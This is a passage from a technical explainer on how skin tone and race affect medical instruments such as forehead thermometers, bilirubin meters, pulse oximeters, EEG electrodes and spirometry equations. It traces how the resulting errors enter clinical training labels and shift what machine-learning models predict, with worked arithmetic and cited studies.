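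Charlton, Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of constitutive pigmentation on the measured emissivity of human skin*, tested this on 65 volunteers. They stuck electrical tape of known emissivity to the inner upper arm, let it warm to skin temperature, and photographed tape and skin with a thermal camera. Then they adjusted the camera's emissivity setting until the skin showed the same temperature as the tape. The average emissivity was 0.972, with no significant difference between skin tones. They suggest this is because pigment lies beneath the skin's outermost layer, and long-wavelength infrared light may not reach that deep.

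However, only one of the 65 volunteers had skin in the "dark" category, and a tiny difference in emissivity would be enough to produce a gap of about the size that Bhavani's group found. A rough calculation from the law of thermal radiation suggests that, for skin at 34 °C in a room at 22 °C, an emissivity 0.01 below the assumed value lowers the reading by about 0.1 °C. Emissivity is an unlikely cause, but Charlton and colleagues' data cannot exclude it.

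It is not safe to assume that forehead thermometers generally read low on dark skin, because studies differ. *Are all thermometers equal?* (Ravi, Vithyananthan and Saidu, 2022) reports that a temporal artery (forehead) thermometer read higher than an oral one in 200 adult outpatients in Kano, Nigeria. A different thermometer model, different staff or a healthier group of patients could explain the reversal.

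Even a thermometer that errs equally on everyone can bias a dataset if staff use it more often on one group. *Inaccuracy of Temporal Thermometer Measurement by Age and Race* (2025), which Dunbar summarizes, reports that Black patients in children's emergency care had 27% higher odds of getting only a forehead reading. Of the study's 1,526 pairs of readings, 26% differed on whether the child had a fever or an abnormally low temperature. Some of that difference could be real change, because the readings were up to 30 minutes apart and some children had taken a fever-reducing drug in between.

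### Whether body temperature itself differs

The forehead thermometers in Bhavani's study gave nearly the same average for Black and White patients, but the oral readings were 0.10 °C higher in Black patients. Other US studies since the 1990s have also found higher oral temperatures in Black patients. Either Black patients were slightly warmer and the forehead thermometer missed the difference, or the two groups were equally warm and the oral thermometer read too high in Black patients.

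Writing each reading as the true temperature plus an error shows what the comparison can establish:

forehead − oral = (true + forehead error) − (true + oral error) = forehead error − oral error

Subtracting one thermometer's reading from the other's cancels out the true temperature, so a real difference in body temperature between the groups cannot by itself explain why the thermometers disagreed more in Black patients. At least one thermometer must have erred differently in the two groups, but we can't tell which from the subtraction.

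Rectal readings are closer to the temperature deep in the body, so they can be used to check both devices. NEJM Clinician describes a study of 987 emergency patients in which oral thermometers detected only 37% of rectal fevers, against 71% for temporal artery (forehead) thermometers. A normal oral reading is therefore weak evidence that a patient has no fever. But oral thermometers rarely gave a false fever, since 99% of patients without a rectal fever had no oral fever either. Unless that figure is much lower for Black patients, most of the extra fevers that oral thermometers found in Bhavani's study were probably real fevers that the forehead thermometers missed.

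Bhavani then joined a study of whether skin pigment itself is associated with higher body temperature. In *Skin melanin is associated with body temperature regulation in humans and mice*, Bongers, Tovar and colleagues (2025) measured oral temperature and forehead skin tone in 275 intensive care patients in Atlanta. Patients with darker skin tended to have higher temperatures, but the correlation was only 0.17, so melanin accounted for about 3% of the variation in temperature between patients. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, treatment and time of measurement, but when they also adjusted for race, neither melanin nor race was significantly associated with temperature.

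That last result leaves open whether melanin has an effect, because melanin and race overlap heavily and only 19% of the patients were White. A statistical model can separate the two only by comparing people of the same race with different skin tones, or people of different races with similar skin tones, and a group of 275 allows few such comparisons. The patient data are compatible with an effect of pigment, of something else that differs by race, such as ancestry or living conditions, or of both.

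Bongers and colleagues tried to separate device error from a real difference by comparing black mice with albino mice of the same strain, which have a mutation that stops them making melanin. The black mice were warmer, at 38.6 °C against 38.4 °C. Gut bacteria can affect body temperature, so the researchers then housed the two groups together for two weeks to even out their bacteria. The gap remained, at 38.6 °C against 38.3 °C. These temperatures were taken with a rectal contact probe, which skin color could hardly have affected, so the difference in the mice is very likely real. It may still come from another effect of the mutation rather than from pigment itself. The mutation disables an enzyme that acts on tyrosine, an amino acid the body also uses to make adrenaline and related hormones, which influence how the body holds heat.

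The study did not include a forehead thermometer, so it provides no direct evidence about one. But it makes it more plausible that Black patients' higher oral temperatures are real. If they are, the case against the forehead thermometer is stronger, because an accurate one would have shown the same gap. The human half of the study cannot confirm that the higher temperatures are real, because it relied on an oral thermometer, one of the two instruments in dispute.

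How an auditor should handle a real difference between groups depends on what the label is meant to record. If the label means "body temperature of 38 °C or more", a real gap of 0.1 °C belongs in the data, and adjusting it away would add an error. If the label means "infected", a higher normal temperature in Black patients would produce more false alarms among those who are uninfected, even with a perfect thermometer.

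### Jaundice meters and brain oximeters

Newborns often develop jaundice, a build-up of the yellow pigment bilirubin, which can damage the brain at high levels. To avoid a blood test, staff hold a transcutaneous bilirubin meter against the baby. The meter shines light into the skin and measures how much returns at 450 nanometers, where bilirubin absorbs strongly, and at 550 nanometers, to allow for hemoglobin. A common model, the JM-105, also compares a short and a long light path to subtract the effect of melanin.

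Bench and newborn studies of that same model found errors in opposite directions on darker skin. Dam-Vervloet, Morsink and colleagues (2024), in *Skin color influences transcutaneous bilirubin measurements*, built artificial newborn skin from dyed liquid under a clear wound dressing. To imitate pigment, they ran the dressing through an office laser printer up to four times. The meter read lower as the skin got darker. At a bilirubin level of 250 micromoles per liter (µmol/L), it read 26 to 132 µmol/L lower than through unpigmented film. Plaza, Roca Saladrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the Variability of Transcutaneous Bilirubin Determinations Between Different Ethnic Groups*, compared the meter with simultaneous blood tests in 148 newborns in Spain. It read too high by an average of 2.47 milligrams per deciliter, or about 43 µmol/L, in the 22 Black newborns and was almost exactly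 right in the 58 White newborns.

The darkest artificial skin was probably darker than most newborns' skin. In *Skin reflectance changes in Kenyan neonates during the first month of life*, Bokser, Koech and colleagues (2025) followed 34 babies and found that their average ITA (a skin-tone angle that is lower for darker skin) fell from 1° in the first week to −23° a month later. An error measured at birth may therefore not hold after a few weeks. The bench test also isolates the optics, while the newborn bilirubin study compares bilirubin in the skin with bilirubin in the blood, and the relation between the two could vary from baby to baby.

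Because doctors decide on treatment from the level in the blood, the newborn evidence should count for more than the bench result in a label audit. Dam-Vervloet and colleagues cite earlier newborn studies that found average errors on darker skin ranging from 52 µmol/L too high to 19 µmol/L too low, but Bokser and colleagues note that studies of newborns have more often found readings that are too high. *Point-of-Care Bilirubin Testing in Neonates* fits that pattern. A larger share of the meter's positive results were false in babies with darker skin, while a machine that analyzed the babies' blood showed no such difference. An auditor who relied on the bench result alone would raise dark-skinned babies' readings when they may need lowering.

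Brain oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the brain from near-infrared light at the forehead, also seem to err in the opposite direction from pulse oximeters. Quaresima, Scholkmann and Ferrari (2023), in *Skin pigmentation bias in regional brain oximetry measurements?*, report a bench test of two commercial devices in which more melanin lowered the readings. Results in patients differ between monitors. *What is new in microcirculation and tissue oxygenation monitoring?* describes records of 4,267 heart surgery patients in which readings differed by less than 2% between racial groups, and an earlier study with another monitor in which initial readings were 8% lower in patients of African heritage. The evidence is thin, and Awad-Pérez, Roldan and Kyriacou (2025), in *In Vitro Evaluation of Confounders in Brain Optical Monitoring*, found only two bench studies of skin pigmentation. Checking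 a brain oximeter against blood also requires a sample from the jugular vein, which is riskier than a needle in the wrist.

### Errors from hair and from formulas

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The suspected problem is hair, not skin pigment. The electrodes need good contact, usually through salt water or gel, and *Systemic Racism in EEG Research* explains that tightly curled hair can hold them off the scalp and absorbs less of the salt water. Poor contact causes noise or missing data. Researchers then discard more recordings from Black participants, or don't recruit them, so missing labels are part of the harm to the dataset.

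In *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups*, Fakorede, Liao and colleagues (2026) used brush-like electrodes that part the hair, and planned hairstyles with participants beforehand. They lost 8.3% of the data from 17 White participants and 9.9% from 17 participants of other backgrounds. A measure of recording precision was statistically equivalent in 16 of 18 comparisons, and in 15 of 18 when they looked only at the nine people with textured hair. This suggests that poor contact causes the usual gap, though the study is small and did not test standard electrodes on the same people. Most laboratories will not have made these changes. *Inclusive electroencephalography practices for Black and Muslim participation* reports that many EEG systems still can't be used effectively with afro-textured hair in its natural state.

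A lung function test can produce a wrong label even when the sensor is accurate. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, including the volume in the first second, known as FEV1. Whether a result counts as normal depends on an equation that predicts the result for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For years these equations also included race. According to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, Black people's measured lung function averages 12% to 15% lower than White people's after allowing for age, sex and height, and race-specific equations treat that lower level as normal.

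Suppose the equation predicts 4.0 liters for a White man and 14% less, or 3.44 liters, for a Black man of the same age and height. If both men blow 3.0 liters, the White man is at 75% of his predicted value and the Black man is at 87%. A clinic that calls anything under 80% abnormal would label the White man's result abnormal and the Black man's normal.

The lower average is a real measurement. The dispute is over whether it reflects healthy variation or the effects of worse air, poverty and untreated illness, and more spirometry on healthy volunteers can't resolve that. A CT scan can help because it shows lung damage without relying on a predicted lung volume. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* applied equations with and without race to current and former smokers. The race-specific equations were no better at explaining abnormalities on the scans, and dropping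 race moved up to 19% of Black participants into a more severe class of lung disease.

Patients' later lung function supports the same conclusion. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* followed patients at one center. Black patients whom the new equation reclassified from normal to abnormal had similar FEV1 trajectories to Black patients who were abnormal under both equations.

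The American Thoracic Society recommended against race-specific equations in 2023. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that the replacement equation is a weighted average of the old ones, so it is "race neutral" only in that everyone gets the same equation. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found that abnormal results rose most among Black patients after the switch. A dataset that spans the change will contain two definitions of "abnormal", but anyone who has the original volumes, ages and heights can recompute the labels.

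### Measuring the same people by a different method

An auditor can try checking any instrument against a method with a different physical basis, as with CT scans for lung function and blood tests for bilirubin. The auditor measures the same people with both methods at about the same time and sees whether the gap between groups persists. If it disappears, the likely cause is the first instrument or the way staff use it. If it persists, the groups in the dataset probably do differ, and the labels should keep the difference. The difference may still be specific to those patients, for example if one group came to the hospital sicker.

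The second method must not share the first one's likely source of error. Charpignon and colleagues describe an Australian comparison of contactless infrared thermometers with temporal artery thermometers, in which the two differed by 0.27 °C on light skin and 0.12 °C on medium-dark skin. Both devices infer body temperature from infrared radiation off the skin, so their closer agreement on medium-dark skin may not mean that the contactless thermometer is more accurate there. If darker skin made both devices read low by the same amount, their readings would agree closely and both be wrong.

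Comparison with a second method is also of limited use when nobody knows that method's error in each group, as with oral and forehead readings. The missing evidence is a third measurement, such as a rectal reading, in people whose skin tone researchers have measured. Bongers and colleagues call for human rectal readings in future studies. If Black patients' rectal temperatures also turned out about 0.1 °C higher, the forehead thermometer would be at fault, whereas a rectal gap of zero would point to the oral one. Detecting a gap of 0.09 °C reliably would take roughly 900 patients in each group, because the confidence intervals in Bhavani's study imply that the difference between a patient's two readings had a standard deviation of about 0.7 °C.

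## Finding every place where the readings enter a dataset

Once an auditor knows how an instrument errs, they need to find where its readings entered the dataset. Searching for columns named "SpO2" is a reasonable start, but it misses some of the most important places, where a doctor acted on a reading or a formula used it and the dataset holds only the result.

A more thorough procedure is to work backward from the data. For each column that a model uses in training or testing, the auditor asks how the values were produced, and keeps asking until the answer is either an instrument or a person's decision. If a person decided, the auditor asks which readings that person had seen. The auditor traces the rows in the same way, asking why these patients are in the dataset and who is missing. Oximeter readings can enter a dataset by six routes.

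| Route | Real example | What to check | Would a search for "SpO2" find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading is the label | A model forecasts whether SpO2 will fall to 92% or lower during surgery | The rule that creates the label | Only if the label's name mentions SpO2 |
| The reading is part of a composite score that serves as the label | A Covid-19 dataset uses SpO2 to calculate SOFA, an organ failure score | The formula, and how it handles missing values | No |
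| The reading prompts a treatment, and the treatment is the label | Intensive care records show who went on a ventilator | The protocols that doctors followed | No |
| The reading is a feature | A model for children under anesthesia takes SpO2 as an input | The list of inputs, including averages and ratios | Usually |
| The reading affects who is included or tested further | A dataset of paired readings leaves out patients who had no arterial blood test | The exclusion rules and the reasons for testing | No |
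| The reading is the reference for a new device | Researchers train a hand-video system to match a fingertip oximeter | The make and model of the reference device | Usually |

A variable's name can also hide which instrument produced it. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, which describes a large public collection of US intensive care records, lists "oxygen saturation" among the values that bedside monitors record continuously. Those values come from an oximeter, but the name would fit an arterial measurement equally well. No one verifies the values before they enter the archive.

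### Oximeter readings as the target

The surgical model in the table is from 2017. Erion and colleagues trained it on 57,173 operations. They labeled a moment in an operation positive if SpO2 fell to 92% or lower within the next five minutes. The only inputs were the previous hour's SpO2 readings, one per minute. They also excluded every moment at which SpO2 had been below 95% in the previous ten minutes. The oximeter's readings therefore entered the dataset as labels, as features and through the rule for inclusion.

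Suppose two patients have a true saturation of 94%, but the oximeter shows 94% for one and 96% for the other. The inclusion rule drops the first patient's data and keeps the second's. The second patient's true saturation has to fall to about 90% before the label turns positive.

Erion and colleagues hoped the model would help hospitals in poorer countries, where anesthesiologists are scarce and an oximeter may be the only monitor. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, the model would be used mostly on patients with dark skin, but they reported no results by skin tone. Forecasting methods have changed a great deal since 2017, but the labeling rule has stayed the same, judging by the eight studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed in 2026.

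Researchers who develop new oxygen sensors often use an ordinary oximeter as the reference because it spares volunteers an arterial needle. In *Remote Blood Oxygen Estimation From Videos Using Neural Networks*, Mathew, Tian and colleagues (2021) used a phone to film the hands of 14 volunteers who held their breath to lower their oxygen levels. They trained neural networks to estimate saturation from slight changes in skin color. A fingertip oximeter supplied both the training targets and the reference values for the test.

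On people outside the training data, the best network was typically off by 2.3 points when the camera filmed the back of the hand. An older method had a smaller error, 2.1 points, although its estimates hardly followed changes in the oximeter's readings. Mathew and colleagues think the older method predicted nearly the same value throughout, which produces small errors when most readings are close together.

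The networks' estimates, again from the back of the hand, correlated more strongly with the oximeter's readings in the four participants with darker skin than in the ten with lighter skin. This does not show that the camera measures oxygen better on dark skin, because four people are very few and the correlation would be the same if the oximeter read two points too high throughout.

In all such studies, "accuracy" means agreement with the oximeter. The error that matters to a patient has two parts:

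estimate − SaO2 = (estimate − SpO2) + (SpO2 − SaO2)

A study with an oximeter as its reference measures only the first part. If a patient's SaO2 is 90% and the oximeter shows 92%, a new device that also shows 92% gets a perfect score, while a device that correctly shows 90% appears to be two points wrong. On skin where the oximeter reads high, the study will therefore favor a device that reproduces the oximeter's error over an accurate one.

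The second part can be large enough to change the conclusion. In *Rapid Adaptation of SpO2 Estimation to Wearable Devices via Transfer Learning*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model for a wristband. Its estimates differed from a Masimo oximeter's readings by 3.2 points, calculated in the same way as ARMS. If the Masimo's own ARMS were 2 points, the wristband's error against arterial blood could be from 1.2 to 5.2 points, depending on how much the two errors cancelled or added up.

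Liang and colleagues first trained the model on a public dataset, using the average of several oximeters as the target. Averaging reduces the random error of each device, but if all of them read high on dark skin, so does the average. They then adjusted the model with recordings from nine people wearing the wristband and the Masimo together. As they note, this avoids clinical calibration against arterial blood, but the wristband inherits any errors the Masimo has. The researchers measured the nine people's skin color and published the range of tones, but not the errors for each tone.

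Researchers can keep oximeter readings out of training data by simulating the data. Optoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and detects the ultrasound that blood emits as it absorbs the light. Kirchner, Jaeger and Frenz (2022), in *Machine learning enabled multiple illumination quantitative optoacoustic oximetry imaging in humans*, trained a model for this method on simulated tissue with varying amounts of melanin. They set the oxygen level in the simulation, so the labels contained no oximeter error. However, the labels were only as useful as the simulation was realistic, and checking its realism required real people.

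For that check they did use a finger oximeter, on five healthy men. It read 95% to 98%, while the model's estimates for an artery in the forearm were 92% or 93% in four of the men and 82% in the fifth. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not judge the accuracy properly without arterial blood. All five men had light skin, and nobody's oxygen was low. When they cut off blood flow to one man's arm, the estimate fell to 56%, but they had no oximeter reading to compare it with because an oximeter needs a pulse.

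### Scores that contain the reading

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, with more points for worse function. Researchers use it as a label for how ill a patient is. It also helps define other labels, such as sepsis, whose standard definition requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two SOFA points.

The respiratory part uses PaO2, the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, divided by FiO2, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. Measuring PaO2 requires an arterial blood sample, which many patients never have. Without one, researchers either estimate PaO2 from SpO2 or score the patient as normal. *Shotgun transcriptome, spatial omics, and isothermal profiling of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, the source of the Covid-19 dataset in the table, uses the SpO2 estimate for the respiratory part and scores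 any part still missing as normal.

*Prognostic Accuracy of SpO2-based Respiratory Sequential Organ Failure Assessment* describes one way to estimate PaO2 from SpO2. PaO2 starts at 100 millimeters of mercury (mmHg) for an SpO2 of 100% and drops by 4 mmHg for each percentage point, reaching 60 at 90%. If a patient breathing ordinary air, which is 21% oxygen, has a true saturation of 90%, a correct reading gives a ratio of 60 / 0.21, or 286. The original SOFA gives two points for a ratio below 300 and one point for a ratio from 300 up to 400. If the oximeter shows 92% instead, the estimated PaO2 is 68, the ratio is 324, and the patient gets one point instead of two, a difference that can decide whether the patient counts as having sepsis.

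A score may not use a patient's measured PaO2 even when the records contain one, because some methods in the same paper replace every patient's PaO2 with an estimate. Other studies mix scores based on PaO2 and SpO2 in one column. In *Exposure to high concentrations of inspired oxygen does not worsen lung injury*, the respiratory score came from SpO2 in the 3.2% of cases without a PaO2. That share is probably too small to matter much, but it could be far larger on an ordinary ward, where arterial tests are rarer. The auditor needs to know which measurement each score came from.

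A new version of the score makes the use of SpO2 official. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, set thresholds for SpO2 divided by FiO2 when there is no arterial sample. Their paper spells out SpO2 as "arterial oxygen saturation", which many readers would take to mean SaO2. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, a review, calls the substitution feasible but says it still needs large trials. According to MDCalc's *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, major critical care guidelines have not yet adopted the new version.

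Ranzani and colleagues mostly scored missing values as normal, a common practice with SOFA. They calculated a total for about a million patients, only 12% of whom had complete data. The patients with complete data had a median SOFA-2 score of 7, compared with 3 overall, and 19.3% of them died in intensive care, compared with 9.5% overall. Doctors order more tests for sicker patients, so much of the difference in scores is real. But some of the low scores probably belong to patients with a failing organ that nobody tested.

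An oximeter can lower a SOFA score even when the formula does not include SpO2. If a doctor decides not to draw arterial blood because of a falsely high reading, PaO2 is missing and the patient gets zero points for the lungs. None of these papers measures how often that happens.

### Patients who never had the test

Skipped tests also affect who is in a dataset. *BOLD* (Matos, Struja and colleagues, 2024) combined three collections of intensive care records into 49,099 pairs of readings to help researchers study and correct oximeter bias. Each pair matches an arterial sample with an SpO2 reading from the five minutes before it, so patients without an arterial sample could not be included.

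In the two collections from a Boston hospital, these criteria removed patients from racial and ethnic minorities at a higher rate than White patients. Matos and colleagues suggest that doctors may draw arterial blood less often from minority patients. The oximeter could be part of the reason, since doctors have less reason to order a painful test when the reading looks fine, but the records do not show why a test was not done.

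The patients most likely to be missing are those whose oximeter readings were so high that nobody suspected their low oxygen. An auditor can look for such gaps by counting how many patients each exclusion step removes from each group, as Matos and colleagues did. The count shows that a group is underrepresented, but it cannot recover the missing patients' SaO2.

### Treatment decisions

Researchers may use a treatment as a label, such as the start of invasive ventilation (breathing by machine through a tube in the windpipe) as a sign that the lungs have failed. If falsely high oximeter readings lead doctors to withhold ventilation from some Black patients who need it, the label will miss those patients. Whether this happens is uncertain; it is plausible, but depends on how much doctors rely on the oximeter.

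Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, tried to measure this in 37,222 admissions from eICU, which covers many US hospitals, and 4,897 from MIMIC-IV, which covers one in Boston. Comparing ventilation rates directly would not answer the question, because Black and White patients may also differ in age, illness and much else. The researchers therefore isolated the part of the difference that passes through the oxygen measurements:

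1. They sorted the data into patients' characteristics before intensive care, such as age and chronic illness; oxygen variables, meaning SpO2, SaO2 and the gap between them; and other measurements in intensive care, such as temperature and lactate.
2. They estimated how often Black patients would receive ventilation with all of these as they were.
3. They estimated it again after replacing only the oxygen variables with the values expected in White patients who had the same characteristics and the same other measurements.
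4. They subtracted the second estimate from the first.

For example, if the first estimate were 30.0% and the second 30.2%, the effect would be −0.2 percentage points. The method combines models that predict the outcome with models that reweight the patients, so an error in one kind distorts the estimate only slightly if the other kind is accurate.

Black patients were less likely to receive ventilation by 0.21 percentage points in eICU and 0.46 in MIMIC-IV, or roughly two and five fewer patients per 1,000. The effect on duration was more pronounced, with Black patients ventilated for 2.3 extra hours in eICU and 7.4 in MIMIC-IV. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect on starting ventilation may be smaller because doctors draw on enough other information when making that decision.

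A model trained on a treatment label therefore does not necessarily inherit the oximeter's bias. The best available estimate of the bias's effect on the decision to ventilate is close to zero. The result for duration does not fit simple undertreatment either. A model that uses long ventilation as a marker of severe illness would rate Black patients as sicker, whereas an SpO2 label makes them look healthier.

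The oximeter may not have caused the extra hours. In both databases, Black patients spent longer on the ventilator when SpO2 was 90% to 95% and at least 10 points above SaO2, which would fit a delay in noticing low oxygen. But the same was true of some patients whose oximeter read at least 10 points too low. Zhang and colleagues note that the MIMIC-IV result resembles known racial differences in end-of-life care and call for more research into the cause.

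The small effect on ventilation rates was estimated only from patients who had at least one arterial sample, so their doctors could often see the true saturation. It therefore provides little evidence about patients for whom the oximeter was the only guide. It also provides little evidence about extra oxygen through a mask, which doctors adjust more directly to SpO2. Because the oxygen variables include SaO2, the effect combines the oximeter's error with any real difference in oxygen between the groups.

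The method also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the oxygen variables and the other measurements. Poor circulation might well affect both, since it can raise lactate and worsen oximeter errors. The published confidence intervals are also surprisingly narrow. The interval for the ventilation rate in MIMIC-IV is −0.56 to −0.36 points. The MIMIC-IV part of BOLD, a similar selection of patients, includes only 336 Black patients, and a ventilation rate in a group that size can have a standard error of two to three points. Much of that uncertainty cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other, but the intervals may still be too narrow.

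Even so, this evidence is stronger than a simpler analysis would provide. When Zhang and colleagues left out the other intensive care measurements, as some earlier studies had, the apparent effect could grow or change direction.

### Models already in use

Nobody has shown that a deployed model makes worse decisions for patients with darker skin because of oximeter error. ICCN (2026), a newsletter for intensive care staff, notes that SpO2 feeds into sepsis alerts, deterioration warnings and self-adjusting ventilators, but that no one has measured how oximeter error affects any of these systems in real use. The closest evidence is an experiment in which replacing SaO2 with SpO2 as an input made research models miss more deaths among patients whose oximeter read too high.

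ICCN advises hospitals to list every model and protocol that takes SpO2 as an input, and to ask the vendors for results by skin tone. This list is sensible but would leave out models whose developers used SpO2 only to make the labels. For example, a sepsis alert could take only blood tests and blood pressure as inputs, yet have been trained on SOFA scores calculated from oximeter readings. To find such models, hospitals would also have to ask vendors how they defined the training labels.

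## What a model learns from labels that err more in one group

When a model trains on an oximeter's labels, the oximeter's errors shift the model's predictions. If the errors are random within each group of patients, simple arithmetic gives the size of the shift.

### The learned risk

Take all the patients in one group who look identical to the model, with the same age, blood pressure and so on. Their *true risk* is the share of them who really have low oxygen. The positive labels among them come from two sources: patients with low oxygen whom the instrument caught, and patients with enough oxygen for whom it gave a false alarm. Adding the two shares gives the *learned risk*, the prediction that a flexible model approaches as its training set grows:

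learned risk = (1 − miss rate) × true risk + false alarm rate × (1 − true risk)

Collecting the terms gives a more convenient form:

learned risk = false alarm rate + (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate) × true risk

Suppose an instrument gives no false alarms but misses 10% of positive cases in one group and 40% in another. Take one patient from each group, both with a true risk of 0.70. A model trained on the instrument's labels learns a risk of 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 for the first patient and 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 for the second. If the hospital acts on any risk above 0.50, the model flags only the first patient. More data from the same instrument will not help, because it only brings the predictions closer to 0.63 and 0.42.

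If the labels contain no false alarms, the model flags a patient when the true risk exceeds the cut-off divided by (1 − miss rate). At a cut-off of 0.50, the true risk must exceed 56% in the first group and 83% in the second. Many medical alerts use a lower cut-off. At 0.10, the thresholds are 11% and 17%, so a patient in the second group still needs about 1.5 times the risk of low oxygen to trigger the alert.

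False alarms raise the lowest risk that a model learns. If the false alarm rate were 20%, even a perfectly healthy patient would have a learned risk of 0.20, and an alert set at 0.10 would flag everyone. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that a cut-off of 0.50 still flags the right patients if misses and false alarms are equally common, but other cut-offs generally do not.

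Patients with a higher true risk still get a higher learned risk than others in their group, but the order can reverse between patients from different groups. A patient in the first group with a true risk of 0.50 gets a learned risk of 0.45, while a patient in the second group with a true risk of 0.70 gets 0.42. If a hospital gives its few intensive care beds to the patients with the highest learned risk, the first patient would get a bed before the second, despite having a lower true risk.

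### When the model cannot tell the groups apart

A model can learn a different miss rate for each group only if its inputs contain information about which group a patient belongs to. Suppose they contain none, and the two groups are the same size. Among patients with a true risk of 0.70, half have a 63% chance of a positive label and half have a 42% chance. The model can only learn the average, so it gives all of these patients a score of 0.525 and flags them.

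The label errors remain, and they now lower the first patient's score as well as the second's. If the second group made up 90% of the data, the average would be 0.44 and the model would flag neither patient.

Real inputs usually fall between these extremes. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) write the learned risk as an average of the groups' learned risks, weighted by the probability that a patient with the given inputs belongs to each group. In the example, if the inputs make it 80% likely that a patient is in the second group, the prediction is 0.80 × 0.42 + 0.20 × 0.63 = 0.46. The prediction drops below 0.50 once the probability of being in the second group passes about 62%.

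A model can learn a group's miss rate even if race and skin tone are left out of its inputs, because other inputs can act as *proxies*, meaning that they correlate with group membership. An auditor can measure the proxies' strength by training a second model to predict the group from the same inputs. The usual score is the second model's AUC, which is 0.5 if its predictions are no better than chance and 1 if they separate the groups completely.

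Jones and colleagues did this for eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient characteristic. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for predicting sex from photographs of the retina to 0.99 for predicting sex from chest X-rays. The AUC for telling White from non-White patients by chest X-ray was 0.94 in one dataset and 0.95 in another. A model that predicts low oxygen from chest X-rays could therefore probably learn much of an oximeter's racial bias without being given the patient's race.

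They then changed 25% of one group's positive labels to negative, trained disease classifiers on the result, and tested them on the original labels. Where the AUC was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. Where the AUC was above 0.9, accuracy fell mainly in the group with the wrong labels, and it fell more as the AUC rose.

All six combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays and all five below it were photographs of skin or retinas, so something else about X-rays might explain part of the pattern. But a further test supports the proposed mechanism. Jones and colleagues froze each trained classifier and retrained only its last layer to predict the patient's group. The classifiers trained on biased labels had encoded more about the group when the images contained more information about it, while those trained on the original labels showed no significant relation of this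 kind. Group membership helps to predict biased labels, so a model trained on them is more likely to encode it.

### Errors that cluster near the cut-off

The simple formula assumes that an instrument is equally likely to miss any positive patient in a group. This assumption is wrong for labels set by a threshold, because the patients an oximeter misses are mostly those just below the cut-off. The model's inputs usually contain some information about how low a patient's saturation is, so the miss rate varies with the inputs.

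Menon and colleagues prove that the formula still holds if the miss rate and false alarm rate are the rates for patients with the same inputs. An auditor who knows only a group's average miss rate will therefore overestimate the harm to very ill patients and underestimate it for borderline ones.

Suppose hypoxemia means a saturation of 92% or lower, and the oximeter's readings have a random scatter of 2 points. Among patients with the same inputs, true saturation has a standard deviation of 3 points. The table shows the risk the model learns for three sets of inputs, with and without a 1.5-point upward shift in the readings.

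| Average saturation of patients with these inputs | True risk | Learned risk with no shift | Learned risk with a 1.5-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| 91% | 63% | 61% | 44% |
| 95% | 16% | 20% | 11% |

At a cut-off of 50%, the shift changes the decision only for patients like those in the middle row. In effect, the model has learned a stricter definition of hypoxemia for the group with the shift, with a threshold of 90.5% instead of 92%.

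The order of patients within each column is still correct. Menon and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of errors that peak near the boundary, provided that misses do not become more common, relative to false alarms, as the true risk rises. Oximeters might break that condition on darker skin, where their error grows when circulation is poor, because the sickest patients often have poor circulation. For example, a patient in shock might have a true risk of 0.80 and a miss rate of 40%, while a patient with good circulation has a true risk of 0.60 and a miss rate of 10%. With no false alarms, the first has a 0.48 chance of a positive label and the second 0.54. A model that takes blood pressure as an input could learn to rank the sicker patient lower, even within one group.

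An experiment on mammograms resembles this kind of error more closely than random flipping does. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tell dense breast tissue from less dense tissue. Radiologists grade density from A to D, and C and D count as dense. In one group, the researchers relabeled 30% of the patients graded C as "not dense". They didn't change the labels of patients graded D, because a mistake is more plausible in a borderline case.

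The researchers grouped the images by which of three manufacturers made the imaging machine, which a model could identify perfectly. For comparison, they also split the same images into three random groups that no model could tell apart. They trained a separate model for each case and chose the cut-off that gave a 10% false positive rate on a validation set, first with the original labels and then with biased ones. The table gives the true positive rate in the group with the wrong labels, measured against the original labels.

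| Group with wrong labels | Share of images | No wrong labels | Biased training, cut-off set on original labels | Biased training, cut-off set on biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random group | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

When a small, recognizable group had the wrong labels, that group suffered nearly all the harm. With the Fujifilm labels wrong and the cut-off set on the original labels, the true positive rates for GE and Hologic changed by less than 0.01. The random group lost little when the cut-off was set on the original labels, but when it was set on biased labels, the true positive rate fell by about 0.09 in all three random groups.

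The Hologic result shows that choosing a cut-off on biased labels can do more harm than training on them. The model had learned to score Hologic's dense images lower, but a cut-off set on the original labels was lower too, which nearly made up for it. In the biased validation set, many dense images were labelled "not dense". Their high scores made them look like false positives, so the researchers had to raise the cut-off to keep the apparent false positive rate at 10%. The model then missed nearly half of the dense images. A hospital could cause the same problem if it used its own oximeter readings to adjust an alert and limit apparent false alarms.

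### Experiments on seven datasets

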